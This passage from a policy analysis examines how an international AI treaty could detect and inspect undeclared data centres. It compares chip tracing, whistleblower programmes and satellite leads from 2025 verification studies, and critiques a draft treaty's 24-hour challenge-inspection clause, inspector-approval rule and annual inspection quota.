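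An AI agency that visited only declared clusters could make the same mistake. A government might put 10,000 H100s in a warehouse and tell no one. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, no developer would present a model trained there to an institute, so nobody could find its risks unacceptable. The rules for cloud companies would not help either, because a government that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report it. Another state might notice the purchases in customs or financial data and ask for a challenge inspection, but the treaty has no procedure for handling the request.

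The threshold would affect the time available to respond. At half speed, those chips would need almost eight months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which might be long enough for a leak or a diplomatic protest to have some effect. They would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. A high threshold therefore suits slow methods of oversight, but only if models below it are safe enough to leave alone.

Belfield's plan would be better at detecting that chips had been diverted. Each advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and a register would record every transfer from the factory to the data centre. If chips went missing, their last recorded holder would be responsible. Belfield thinks random audits of suppliers and data centres would probably uncover the diversion of as many chips as a leading training run requires. The audits would show who had lost the chips but not where they were, so finding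 the building that housed them would still require the detection methods that other researchers studied in 2025.

Even if the agency knew the site's address, it would have no agreed way to enter. Members could stop exporting chips to the suspected state, but the 10,000 chips it already had would keep working. Belfield's point about stockpiling applies to a country that wants to keep up with the leaders for years, not to a single forbidden training run, which needs only the chips already in the warehouse.

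Changes to the chips might address the problem of hidden clusters. Belfield describes a security feature that slows or stops a chip unless it regularly receives a new digital certificate. If another party withheld the certificates, a hidden cluster of these chips would slow down or stop without an inspector having to find it. Another feature estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a coded message. A missing response could automatically trigger an inspection, though Belfield does not propose this. Neither feature would work on older chips that lack the hardware, or on chips from a country that chose not to install it.

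Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters because he assumes that the danger lies with the biggest training runs and that these will keep growing. By 2030, he writes, a leading run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Computing on that scale would be hard to hide. He accepts that his plans would make less sense if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for such large facilities.

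MIRI's researchers worry instead about the total number of unmonitored chips, so their draft covers small clusters too. If they are right, inspections of the largest clusters would miss much of what matters. In Belfield's view, a secret project would need a site so large that satellites should detect it, but other states would still need a way to find out what was inside.

The IAEA eventually added such powers to its routine inspections. INFCIRC/153 lets the agency request a special inspection if it thinks its information is inadequate, and the agency used this provision to make a request to North Korea in 1993. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places, sometimes at 24 hours' notice. The agency approved the protocol in 1997, forty years after beginning work, and it binds only states that choose to accept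 it.

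## Two 2025 studies of how inspectors would find undeclared data centres

A right of access to undeclared places, like the one in the Additional Protocol, helps only if inspectors know which place to visit. Two long studies from July 2025 examine how states might find an AI data centre that a government wanted to hide. Mauricio Baker of the American research institute RAND wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* with four co-authors, and Ben Harack of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* with 26 co-authors. Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute worked on both, so their findings are not entirely independent.

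Both studies deal mostly with how to check what the computers in a known data centre are doing without exposing the owner's secrets. They treat hidden sites mainly as a gap that other methods have to fill.

### Six layers, and inspections outside them

Baker and colleagues study how to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, which they define as work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security and chip design, and looked for ways to defeat each method they considered. In their scheme, a verifier has to establish that a state has described its declared computing accurately, that this computing obeys the rules, that declared clusters are not doing secret work, and that there are no undeclared clusters.

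A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these checks was easiest to beat, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest check. If a verifier had a 95% chance of noticing secret work in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the government would build a hidden one and have about a 30% chance of being caught.

Each of the six layers is a set of methods that could cover all four checks if fully developed. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power draw. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Taps and sensors sit in data centres the verifier already knows about, so Baker and colleagues pair them with two other methods for hidden clusters. A verifier could trace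 a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, or servers could come in tamper-proof cases that block forbidden work.

Several layers together should be much harder to evade than one. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5%. The chances probably aren't independent, though, because a small, loyal and closely watched staff would weaken all three layers at once. Baker and colleagues call the reliability of these layers unclear.

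Baker and colleagues list inspections of suspected sites among 15 supplementary methods, not among the six layers. They rank these methods lower because each either is too narrow to complete one of the four checks or can clearly be evaded even when done well. They cover inspections in one short paragraph, which says that inspectors would visit sites already identified from satellite images or public information.

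That ranking is reasonable for inspections as a way to find clusters, but it understates their value for confirming an allegation that the accused government denies.

### Where the leads would come from

The usual argument for building an agreement around chips is that they are physical. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which people can copy and share. But a hidden cluster can still be hard to find, because each kind of evidence that might lead inspectors to it has a fairly obvious countermeasure.

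| Lead | What it might reveal | How a government could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images, including infrared | New construction, cooling equipment, waste heat | Build underground, underwater or inside another kind of facility |
| Electricity supply | A dedicated substation or a power plant next door | Spread the chips over several sites |
| Supplier records | Orders for chips and other specialised parts | Forge documents or buy through intermediaries |
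| News reports and social media | Unexplained building work | Keep the builders quiet |
| Chip tracing | Chips missing from their declared place | Use chips that entered the country before tracing began |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | First-hand accounts of the site | Use few staff and watch them closely |
| National intelligence | Any of the above, without the government's cooperation | Strong counterintelligence |

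Electricity use is a useful lead only where a site draws an unusual amount in a small space, and water use is a weaker lead because operators can avoid it. Evaporative cooling consumes about 1,800 to 2,900 litres per megawatt-hour, so a cluster of 10,000 H100s, drawing roughly 14 megawatts with its servers and cooling, might use 25,000 to 40,000 litres an hour. But the operator could instead install chillers, which use more electricity and no water.

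Hiding a data centre from one detection method can make it easier to find by another. For example, only a few companies have built data centres underwater, so if a government hired one to avoid satellite detection, that company's staff could report the project. Building underground would require skills that are less rare, but it would still cost more and involve more people than building an ordinary data centre.

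Open-source researchers have become much better at locating data centres since the two studies appeared. Epoch AI, an American research group, maps them using satellite images and other public information. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. The estimate a year earlier was 15%. The researchers found some sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

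Most of the mapped sites, though, are in the United States and belong to companies that were not trying very hard to hide them. Epoch AI also says that data centres below 100 megawatts are less likely to attract reports, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A 100-megawatt site could power about 70,000 H100s, which at half speed would reach the US–China draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in eight hours. Even a complete picture of a building may not show who is using the computers inside.

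Chip tracing does not require inspectors to spot a building, because missing chips would raise suspicion. Baker and colleagues expect existing chips to be difficult to trace, but suggest that states could retroactively verify the owners and locations of many of them. The problem now looks larger than they implied. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total.

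China could declare smuggled chips to inspectors, but nobody could check the declaration against export records. A tracing system that started today would begin with an uncertainty of 1.3 million H100-equivalents, the gap between the low and high estimates. That is almost the capacity of Colossus 2, the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts at 1.4 million.

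### Whistleblowers at a site that does not officially exist

Baker and colleagues give the most attention to people as a source of leads, because a large AI project involves so many of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to the first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many people who would know about a secret data centre, such as builders, maintenance workers, chip suppliers and the officials who ordered it.

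Inspectors are more likely to receive a report about a big project because more people know about it. Suppose each participant independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation. The chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could automate much of the engineering, which would reduce the number of people involved, though governments would still need some people to build and run the site.

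Ordinary secure messaging might not protect a whistleblower whose government can film the room or tamper with the computer. So Baker and colleagues propose that a state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. All visits would last equally long so that no one is singled out. Inside, an employee could read the employer's declarations and point out anything false. Rewards and offers of asylum might encourage people to speak.

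This plan is flawed for hidden clusters because the state draws up the list of employees and has every reason to omit the staff of a data centre it denies having. Baker and colleagues reply that a verifier could look for missing names in scientific publications and on social media, and that any impostors on the list could themselves become whistleblowers. Searching for missing names would work better for well-known AI researchers than for electricians. Suppliers' employees may be more promising witnesses, since suppliers have other customers and are publicly known.

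### What inspectors would do when they arrived

Baker and colleagues do not set out a procedure for visiting a suspected site, but inspectors could use several practices they describe elsewhere in the study. For example, inspectors could check the identifiers on any chips they found against chip-tracing records to learn who last had legitimate custody of them.

To find hidden rooms in declared data centres, Baker and colleagues borrow a different method from the IAEA. IAEA inspectors check a nuclear plant's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure the building has no secret rooms or pipes. Data centre inspectors would look for space that could hold extra chips. Security cameras designed to reveal tampering could later help confirm that nobody was moving hardware in or out.

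Inspectors can see where the walls and cables go while a data centre is being built, but they would need a more intrusive survey once it was full of servers, as thousands already are. Design checks also depend on a government submitting the plans, so they cannot replace a right to visit buildings whose plans it has not submitted.

Secrets may be easier to protect in a challenge inspection than in the checks that the two studies concentrate on. A verifier needs some access to a model's code, data or behaviour to establish whether the model complies with the rules. Baker and colleagues want most such tests to produce only a yes or no, since even a few kilobytes of output could leak a valuable algorithm. At an undeclared site, inspectors might only have to count chips, and the inspected state's officials could accompany them throughout, as in nuclear arms control.

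If the evidence is still inconclusive, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating steps. A verifier could ask for clarification, then investigate the facility or organisation more intensively, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that a state turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. The second step comes close to a challenge inspection. A pause would be less useful, because the verifier could confirm that declared clusters had stopped, but an undeclared one could keep running.

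Baker and colleagues say in a footnote that if a state refuses to cooperate, others could presume that it has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state may have other reasons to refuse. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services worked and foreign powers would use the information against him. American-led teams found no significant weapons stockpiles in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. A government could refuse access to a data centre for similar reasons, especially if its intelligence agencies used the building.

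The presumption is most useful if the agreement defines refusal precisely, which requires the rules that Baker and colleagues leave out. They say they are studying verification methods, not the organisations that would apply them. They do not specify who may request an inspection, whether anyone can block it, how much notice the inspected state gets or which rooms it may close. The book draft at least sets a 24-hour deadline for access.

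Their one comment that bears on notice is that saving a few hours elsewhere may not be worth much if states would take days to request clarification and deliberate. They argue this sensibly for violations that take months, as those in their study would by definition. But a cluster that could finish a forbidden run in two days might be done before the states had finished deliberating.

### Clusters that are too small or too scattered

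The threshold of "thousands" of chips excludes much that other proposals would forbid. A cluster of 500 H100s, which is below Baker and colleagues' threshold, could break the US–China draft's rule by reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in about 47 days at half speed. They say it might be practical to set the threshold even higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because the leading developers were approaching that scale in early 2025.

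Baker and colleagues have a reasonable argument against setting the limit much lower. One hundred high-end gaming cards, which anybody can buy, have about the same computing power as 33 H100s, so to enforce a limit in the tens of chips, a verifier would have to make sure that nobody was secretly collecting gaming cards. The US–China draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 50 cards. Baker and colleagues accept that smaller systems could also be dangerous, and that better chips and algorithms will make any fixed limit easier to break over time. They see verification as a way to gain time for defences against the newest AI capabilities, not as a permanent barrier.

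Scattered clusters are a harder problem for inspectors than small ones. Baker and colleagues count chips as one large cluster if a single organisation controls them, even when they are in many places. If 10,000 H100s were divided equally among 20 ordinary buildings, each building would hold 500 chips and need little more than 0.7 megawatts, so little would show up in satellite images or electricity records. Inspectors who got into one building would find 500 chips and would still have to show that these were working with 9,500 others elsewhere.

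How serious this is depends on how well developers can train a model across distant sites. Baker and colleagues say such training is increasingly successful, which poses a challenge for inspections, but whistleblowers and chip tracing could still work. MIRI likewise expects advances in distributed training and algorithms to make indirect ways of monitoring chips easier to defeat.

### The Oxford report's harder assumptions

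Harack and colleagues make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that distributed training will work with almost no loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to govern even this secret work in detail. They reason that a verification method that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

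They consider five kinds of agreement: sharing knowledge, sharing resources such as chips, pooling resources for a common goal, preparing for AI emergencies, and regulating AI. States could already verify agreements to pool resources, as well as many agreements to share knowledge or chips if the sender could tolerate the risk of misuse. They judge that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify then.

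Hidden sites matter most for regulation. A government can prove that it has a data centre by showing it to people, but to prove that it has no others, it would in principle have to account for every place where one could be. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors account for chips instead, because their supply is limited. The more chips a state can show are in permitted work, the fewer remain for a secret project. Secret chip production could make this calculation wrong, though Harack and colleagues note that money and skilled people committed to known factories are not available for secret ones.

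Satellites and intelligence would then help check that declarations are complete. Harack and colleagues think these methods are crucial for limiting undeclared sites but poor at revealing what a computer is calculating. To find that out, they want physical access to declared data centres. All the states involved would inspect the hardware, monitor it continuously afterwards, and send encrypted records of its work to a neutral data centre they had built together. Computers there would test the records against the rules and release only the results.

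This gives on-site access a large role, but one based on cooperation. The summary of the report emphasises four kinds of technique: checks a state can make by itself, features on the chip, devices elsewhere in the data centre, and methods centred on personnel. These do not include short-notice visits to suspected sites. The summary also lists seven political choices states would face, including how long to delay checks for the sake of security and whether to call in human judgement only when automated systems give ambiguous signals. The list does not include who could demand a visit to an undeclared site.

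The two teams disagree about how much an agreement can rely on personnel. Baker and colleagues base three of the six layers on them, partly because states could set these layers up quickly. Harack and colleagues agree about the speed but think methods based on personnel are too unreliable and pose too many security problems to support an agreement on their own. If Harack and colleagues are right, the case for challenge inspections is stronger, because allegations from insiders would need physical confirmation before other governments acted on them.

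One of the Oxford proposals would make that confirmation more complicated. Armies may refuse to disclose where their AI chips are, since an enemy could attack the chips. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest exploring data centres built in containers, which inspectors would verify before the owner moved them to secret locations. Monitoring devices would continue to report on the chips without revealing their location. A secret location would then no longer be evidence of cheating. Another state's satellite might spot a legal container, and a challenge inspection would then reveal where the chips were. A treaty would need some way for the owner to prove that the container was registered without letting inspectors in.

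Their simpler advice is to avoid the conflict by keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. A government could do this before any treaty exists, and it would make later inspections easier to accept.

### Readiness at the end of 2026

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that engineers might design, build and install verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to develop the chips and then make enough of them to matter. Baker and colleagues were also more hopeful about separate devices, which could work with existing chips, but noted that analysing the devices' data still involved unsolved problems.

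Engineers have since begun to build such devices. In August 2026, Perrigo reported in TIME magazine's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group was working on technology that could make an AI slowdown possible. The engineering firm Amodo describes one approach in *Network Traffic Hashing*. A tap copies all the traffic on a data centre's network link, and a device turns it into hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. The owner can keep the data secret, but cannot later swap it for more innocent data without changing the fingerprints.

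This is close to one of the two designs in the Oxford report. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by other engineers, describes how a verifier might use the fingerprints. The verifier would check random samples from records the owner had already committed to, and could link each step of a model's work to particular hardware and a particular time. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of what states might prove this way, such as that a cluster is only running existing models and not training new ones.

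None of this equipment would find a hidden cluster, because someone has to install it first, but it could help indirectly. If inspectors could account for nearly all the work in declared data centres, a government that wanted to cheat would have to use undeclared ones, and intelligence agencies could concentrate on looking for those.

The equipment is also unfinished. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes many parts of its draft scheme for checking activity inside data centres as needing extensive work. The Oxford estimate of several months could still be right, but it assumed a focused effort that no government has announced. States negotiating now therefore could not count on the devices.

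AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China send auditors into each other's leading AI companies. These companies already keep detailed logs of experiments and often record employees' screens. Auditors with access to these records would probably notice a large forbidden project inside a company, though not one in a secret government laboratory.

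David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, argues in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Such a shutdown would be extremely expensive, but it would simplify a challenge inspection because any AI cluster that inspectors found running would be a violation. TAISC's single permitted laboratory would simplify inspection in much the same way.

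## The book draft: a challenge inspection clause with numbers

The draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would let data centres keep running, but any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared and monitored facility would break it, whatever the cluster was computing. The treaty would also create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), and a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the agency calling for an inspection.

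The drafters write on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and that readers should treat the numbers "only as guesses". They kept the numbers to make the text more concrete. At least one number changed before publication. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version, Scher (2025) put the limit for an unmonitored cluster at about eight H100-equivalents. Still, a guess of 24 hours can be tested, unlike a promise to negotiate.

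### From a suspicion to a vote

Under Article X of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the ISIA may inspect a suspected site if there is "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The drafters don't define "credible", but Article II defines dangerous AI activities as those that substantially raise the risk of someone creating superintelligence, including early steps towards it. These include training above the limits, hiding chips and doing research that the treaty bans, so the suspected site could be a university laboratory with very few chips. In his talk, Scher described a narrower purpose, where one country thinks another is building a secret data centre and asks for an inspection.

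A member state can request an inspection, or the Executive Council can start one based on an analysis by the ISIA's Information Consolidation division, which would collect intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has only the first route, and no state has used it. The second might be easier to use because no government would have to accuse another openly. A small country that feared retaliation could give its satellite images to the division instead of requesting an inspection itself.

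The draft also protects employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who inform, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Confidentiality agreements could not stop informants from reporting, and other member states would have to offer them asylum and safe-conduct papers. Asylum would probably protect informants better than the draft's ban on retaliation, since the government under suspicion would have to enforce that ban at home. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at every cluster size from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. They rate satellite and aerial images as only somewhat useful at 1,000 and give them no rating at 100.

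Article X also forbids states from using deliberate concealment that impedes other states' satellites and sensors. A government that disguised a cooling plant might therefore break the treaty even if the building contained no AI chips. The drafters don't explain how to distinguish deliberate concealment from ordinary construction, such as a roof.

Once the council has the information, it can ask any country (including non-members) for more, propose an inspection, or drop the matter. The council has 15 members, and an inspection needs a majority (the US–China draft requires consensus).

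The draft sets no clear deadline for this decision. A paragraph on changes to technical definitions gives the council 24 hours to look for consensus before it votes, but it is unclear whether this rule applies to inspections. If the council asks for more information first, the draft does not limit how long it may wait for a reply.

A state could also begin by requesting clarification. The suspected government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, after which the accuser could ask for an inspection. According to the notes to *Article XI* in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's 10-day limit because digital developments spread quickly, and even five days may be too long.

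A suspected country could learn of a planned inspection from the council's discussion. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China, would always have seats. If the United States asked for an inspection in China, a Chinese representative would presumably hear the evidence and could vote on the request, because the draft has no rule excluding the states concerned. The countries most likely to run a large secret project would therefore have notice from the start of the council's debate, before the 24 hours began.

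### What a cluster can compute in 24 hours

The 24 hours start when the ISIA calls for the inspection. That is much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could give the operators of an undeclared site five days. How much faster an AI treaty needs to be depends on what a cluster could do in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the training limits, which are the same in both MIRI drafts. They assume that the operator trains with 8-bit numbers and gets half of the chips' theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this works out at roughly its full 16-bit speed, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 24 hours, which is 86,400 seconds, 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform:

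10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so this is just under the limit. An operator could not lower the count by using lower-precision numbers, because it uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations.

The figures for other cluster sizes use the same rate. The last column is Scher and colleagues' rough judgement of how hard a data centre of that size would be to find.

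| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 24 hours | Share of the 10²⁴ limit | Time to reach the limit | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 860% | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 86% | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10²² | 8.6% | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 0.9% | 117 days | Starting to become quite difficult |

With 24 hours' notice, a cluster of 10,000 could cross the limit before the operators had to admit the inspectors if the run had started more than about four hours before the call. A run that started at the moment of the call would fall about four hours short, but the ISIA would call for an inspection because it suspected that something was already going on. A cluster of 100,000 would need no head start and could finish before the inspectors landed.

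These are fast runs. At half the 16-bit speed, every cluster would take twice as long, but a run on 10,000 H100-equivalents that was more than 57% complete at the time of the call would still finish before the deadline.

Smaller clusters become more worrying if the operators start from an existing model. The draft sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that predate the treaty. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach that in 28 hours, and one of 10,000 in under three. Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they expect that anyone will be able to download many of them.

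The deadline is hardest to meet for large clusters, but other states are also most likely to know about those. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably track data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Ideally, then, the agency would have asked about such a building before anyone switched the chips on. For a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents, a day more or less hardly matters, but nobody may know where to send the inspectors. Clusters between these sizes can pose both problems. One of 3,000 might escape notice, and it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under four days.

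Better algorithms would make the 24-hour deadline for access less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The treaty would ban the research behind this trend. If the ban failed and the trend continued for two years, about 1,100 H100-equivalents could do what takes 10,000 now, and the deadline would still be the same.

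Twenty-four hours is probably close to the shortest practical deadline for a team that has to fly in. To keep a cluster of 10,000 to a tenth of the limit, inspectors would have to be inside within three hours of the start of the run. They could rarely travel that fast, even if the council voted at once. The draft suggests that a team should be able to reach declared facilities within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, but nobody can arrange that for a site whose location is secret.

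So governments could not rely on an inspection under Article X to stop a run on a large cluster. The inspection could show afterwards that the cluster existed, which would give other governments grounds to act before the operators did anything further with it. Scher and colleagues defend challenge inspections mainly because, without a credible threat of detection, states may fear that their rivals will cheat. Inspectors can provide that threat even if they arrive after the run has finished, as long as there is still something to find.

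### What can leave the building in 24 hours

The chips would be hard to remove. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each and more than 160 tonnes in total. Workers would have to unplug the servers, take them out of their racks and load them onto at least eight large lorries, possibly in view of other states' satellites. Newer hardware is more compact but still heavy. A GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia cabinet that the draft gives as an example of a covered cluster, has the computing capacity of about 180 H100s, so about 55 cabinets, weighing around 75 tonnes in total, would replace the 1,250 servers.

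The operators would also leave a recognisable building behind. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who walks into a large data centre will identify it at once from the racks and cooling equipment. They are right, but an empty hall proves only that there was a data centre, and a government could say that it had housed ordinary servers and was due for refurbishment.

Other rules in the draft help a little here. States must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and may not destroy any without the ISIA's supervision. Broken chips count as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction. An operator who crushed the chips on site would therefore commit a further violation, and inspectors could still count the remains.

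A small cluster is easier to move. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building already exceed the limit, but together they weigh less than 400 kilograms, and two people with a van could remove them in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for clusters down to 100 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful at 16.

Digital evidence is much easier to get rid of. An operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete its records in minutes, or destroy the key if the files are encrypted. This would help a great deal at a declared data centre accused of exceeding the training limit, or at a laboratory accused of banned research, where the evidence is mostly files and what the staff remember. It would not help much at a secret site, because the chips themselves are the violation. Article X sets the same one-day deadline for all these cases, which is fairly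 strict for secret sites but lenient for the others, since a day is long enough to delete the files.

The operators would also want to save the trained model. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. During the 24 hours, the draft allows officials to watch the site and inspect "any people or vehicles leaving". This closes the gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts people and their private cars. But the operators could instead send the model elsewhere over a 10-gigabit network connection in less than three minutes, and Article X does not mention network connections.

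The drafters could add a duty to disconnect the site when the ISIA calls for an inspection, but this would be damaging if the suspicion was wrong and the building served hospitals or banks. A duty to record all outgoing traffic would do less damage and would let inspectors check later how much had left and when. But it would depend on equipment at a site that the government may deny exists, and on the government's willingness to switch it on.

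The draft also leaves unclear who would carry out the exit checks. It assigns them to officials "from a signatory Party or the ISIA". Read literally, that includes the suspected state, so its own police could search the lorries. Other governments might send embassy staff if the site was near the capital, but the host has no stated duty to let them travel there. If the first foreign officials arrived at hour 20, their exit checks would cover only the last four hours.

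Those officials would also need to know where the site ends. The book draft has none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on perimeters. Omitting them saves time in theory but leaves room for the same disputes. Suppose a government agreed that a hall was the suspected site, but a service tunnel ran from its basement to a factory across the road. Inspectors would have no agreed way to include the factory before the 24 hours were over.

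### Inspectors whom both sides accept

The team would consist of ISIA officials "approved by both" the inspected Party and the Party that requested the inspection. The agency would work with governments to keep lists of approved inspectors. The drafters don't explain the rule, but a government would want it because foreign experts in a sensitive building could be spies. A state that can refuse individual inspectors is also more likely to sign. MIRI's summary of the later draft calls challenge inspections "short-notice neutral examinations", and approval by both sides is one way to make a team neutral.

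The Chemical Weapons Convention protects the inspected state differently. Article IX has the OPCW's Director-General designate the team from a special list, which the Director-General draws up in advance under Part X of the Verification Annex. A state can object to people on the agency's lists beforehand, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it may not ask for anyone on the team to be removed.

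The book draft has no such cut-off. Article X gives the inspected Party 24 hours to grant access but sets no deadline for approving inspectors and no limit on how many it may reject. A government could announce at hour 23 that the site was open, then reject each person the ISIA proposed. It could claim to have met the deadline, and the council would have to decide whether this amounted to a refusal. The operators would have until the dispute ended, and at the rate above a cluster of 10,000 would perform another 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP each day.

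The lists may be meant to prevent this. If each government had approved its inspectors on joining the treaty and could not withdraw approval during a crisis, the ISIA could send a team at once. But the text doesn't say that approval in advance is binding. One more sentence would settle this, perhaps by requiring each state to keep at least 50 names on its list and freezing the list as soon as someone requests an inspection.

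A double veto could also leave very few inspectors to send. If the agency had 200 inspectors and each of the two governments independently accepted half of them, about 50 would be acceptable to both. But rivals would probably not choose independently. Each might accept the inspectors it expected to be sympathetic and reject those the other side preferred, leaving hardly anyone.

The rule cannot be followed as written when the agency starts the process itself. If the council acts on the division's analysis, no Party has requested the inspection, so nobody can give the second approval. On one reading, the inspected Party's approval would then be enough, which would give that Party sole control over the team. On another, the council member that proposed the inspection would stand in for the missing Requesting Party. A hostile government could argue that the condition was impossible to meet,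 so the inspection could not go ahead. The US–China draft has the same gap, because Scher and colleagues kept both the second route and the double approval.

This is probably an oversight, and it would be easy to fix by letting the Director-General approve the team when no state has made a request. The fix would be worthwhile because the second route is the draft's main way of dealing with governments' reluctance to accuse one another.

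Once inside, inspectors must take "absolute care" to protect the inspected Party's sensitive information and may give the council only information relevant to the treaty. Article X does not list what they may examine. It also does not provide for an observer from the Requesting Party, although the Chemical Weapons Convention allows one. Since the findings go to the council, a Requesting Party without a seat there would have no stated right to see them and might have to rely on other governments to learn whether its suspicion was correct.

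The inspectors would also have to judge for themselves what is pertinent. If they found 5,000 AI chips in a codebreaking centre, the number of chips would clearly matter to the council. The centre's purpose might also matter if it helped to show that nobody was training a model there, but the purpose is what the government would most want to keep secret.

### Twenty inspections a year

The clause also limits the ISIA to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state's territory, though the council can change the limit by majority vote. The drafters do not explain why they chose 20. A limit protects states from harassment and makes it harder to use inspections for espionage, although the council's vote on each request already provides some protection against both.

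The same limit applies to every country, so China and Luxembourg would each face up to 20 inspections. Whether that is enough for China depends on how good the leads are. Suppose 200 buildings in a country looked suspicious and one contained a hidden cluster. Inspecting 20 of them at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. If the government had split the chips among five of the buildings, the chance of finding at least one of the five would rise to 41%. If a whistleblower provided the exact address, one inspection might be enough.

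One of MIRI's own ideas would use up the quota quickly. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit all aluminium smelters, which use as much electricity as a large data centre, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. China has far more than 20 smelters. The agency could perhaps treat these visits as part of the general registration of chips, since the draft sets no quota on the on-site inspections for that purpose. But a government that wanted to keep inspectors out would insist on counting them towards the quota.

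Every inspection of a Party counts toward its quota, no matter who requested it. A state friendly to that Party could therefore use up the quota by requesting inspections of harmless sites, although each request would need a majority of the council. Exhausting the quota would also encourage cheating. If the ISIA carried out its 20th inspection in September, the government would know that it faced no more until the new year unless the council raised the limit. The agency would do better to keep several inspections in reserve, leaving fewer than 20 to use freely.

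The United States and the Soviet Union argued over a quota of this kind in the nuclear test ban talks. In 1960 Washington suggested 20 inspections, the same number as in the book draft, and Moscow replied with three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association, but the two sides still disagreed about the number, and in 1963 the dispute stood at three against seven.

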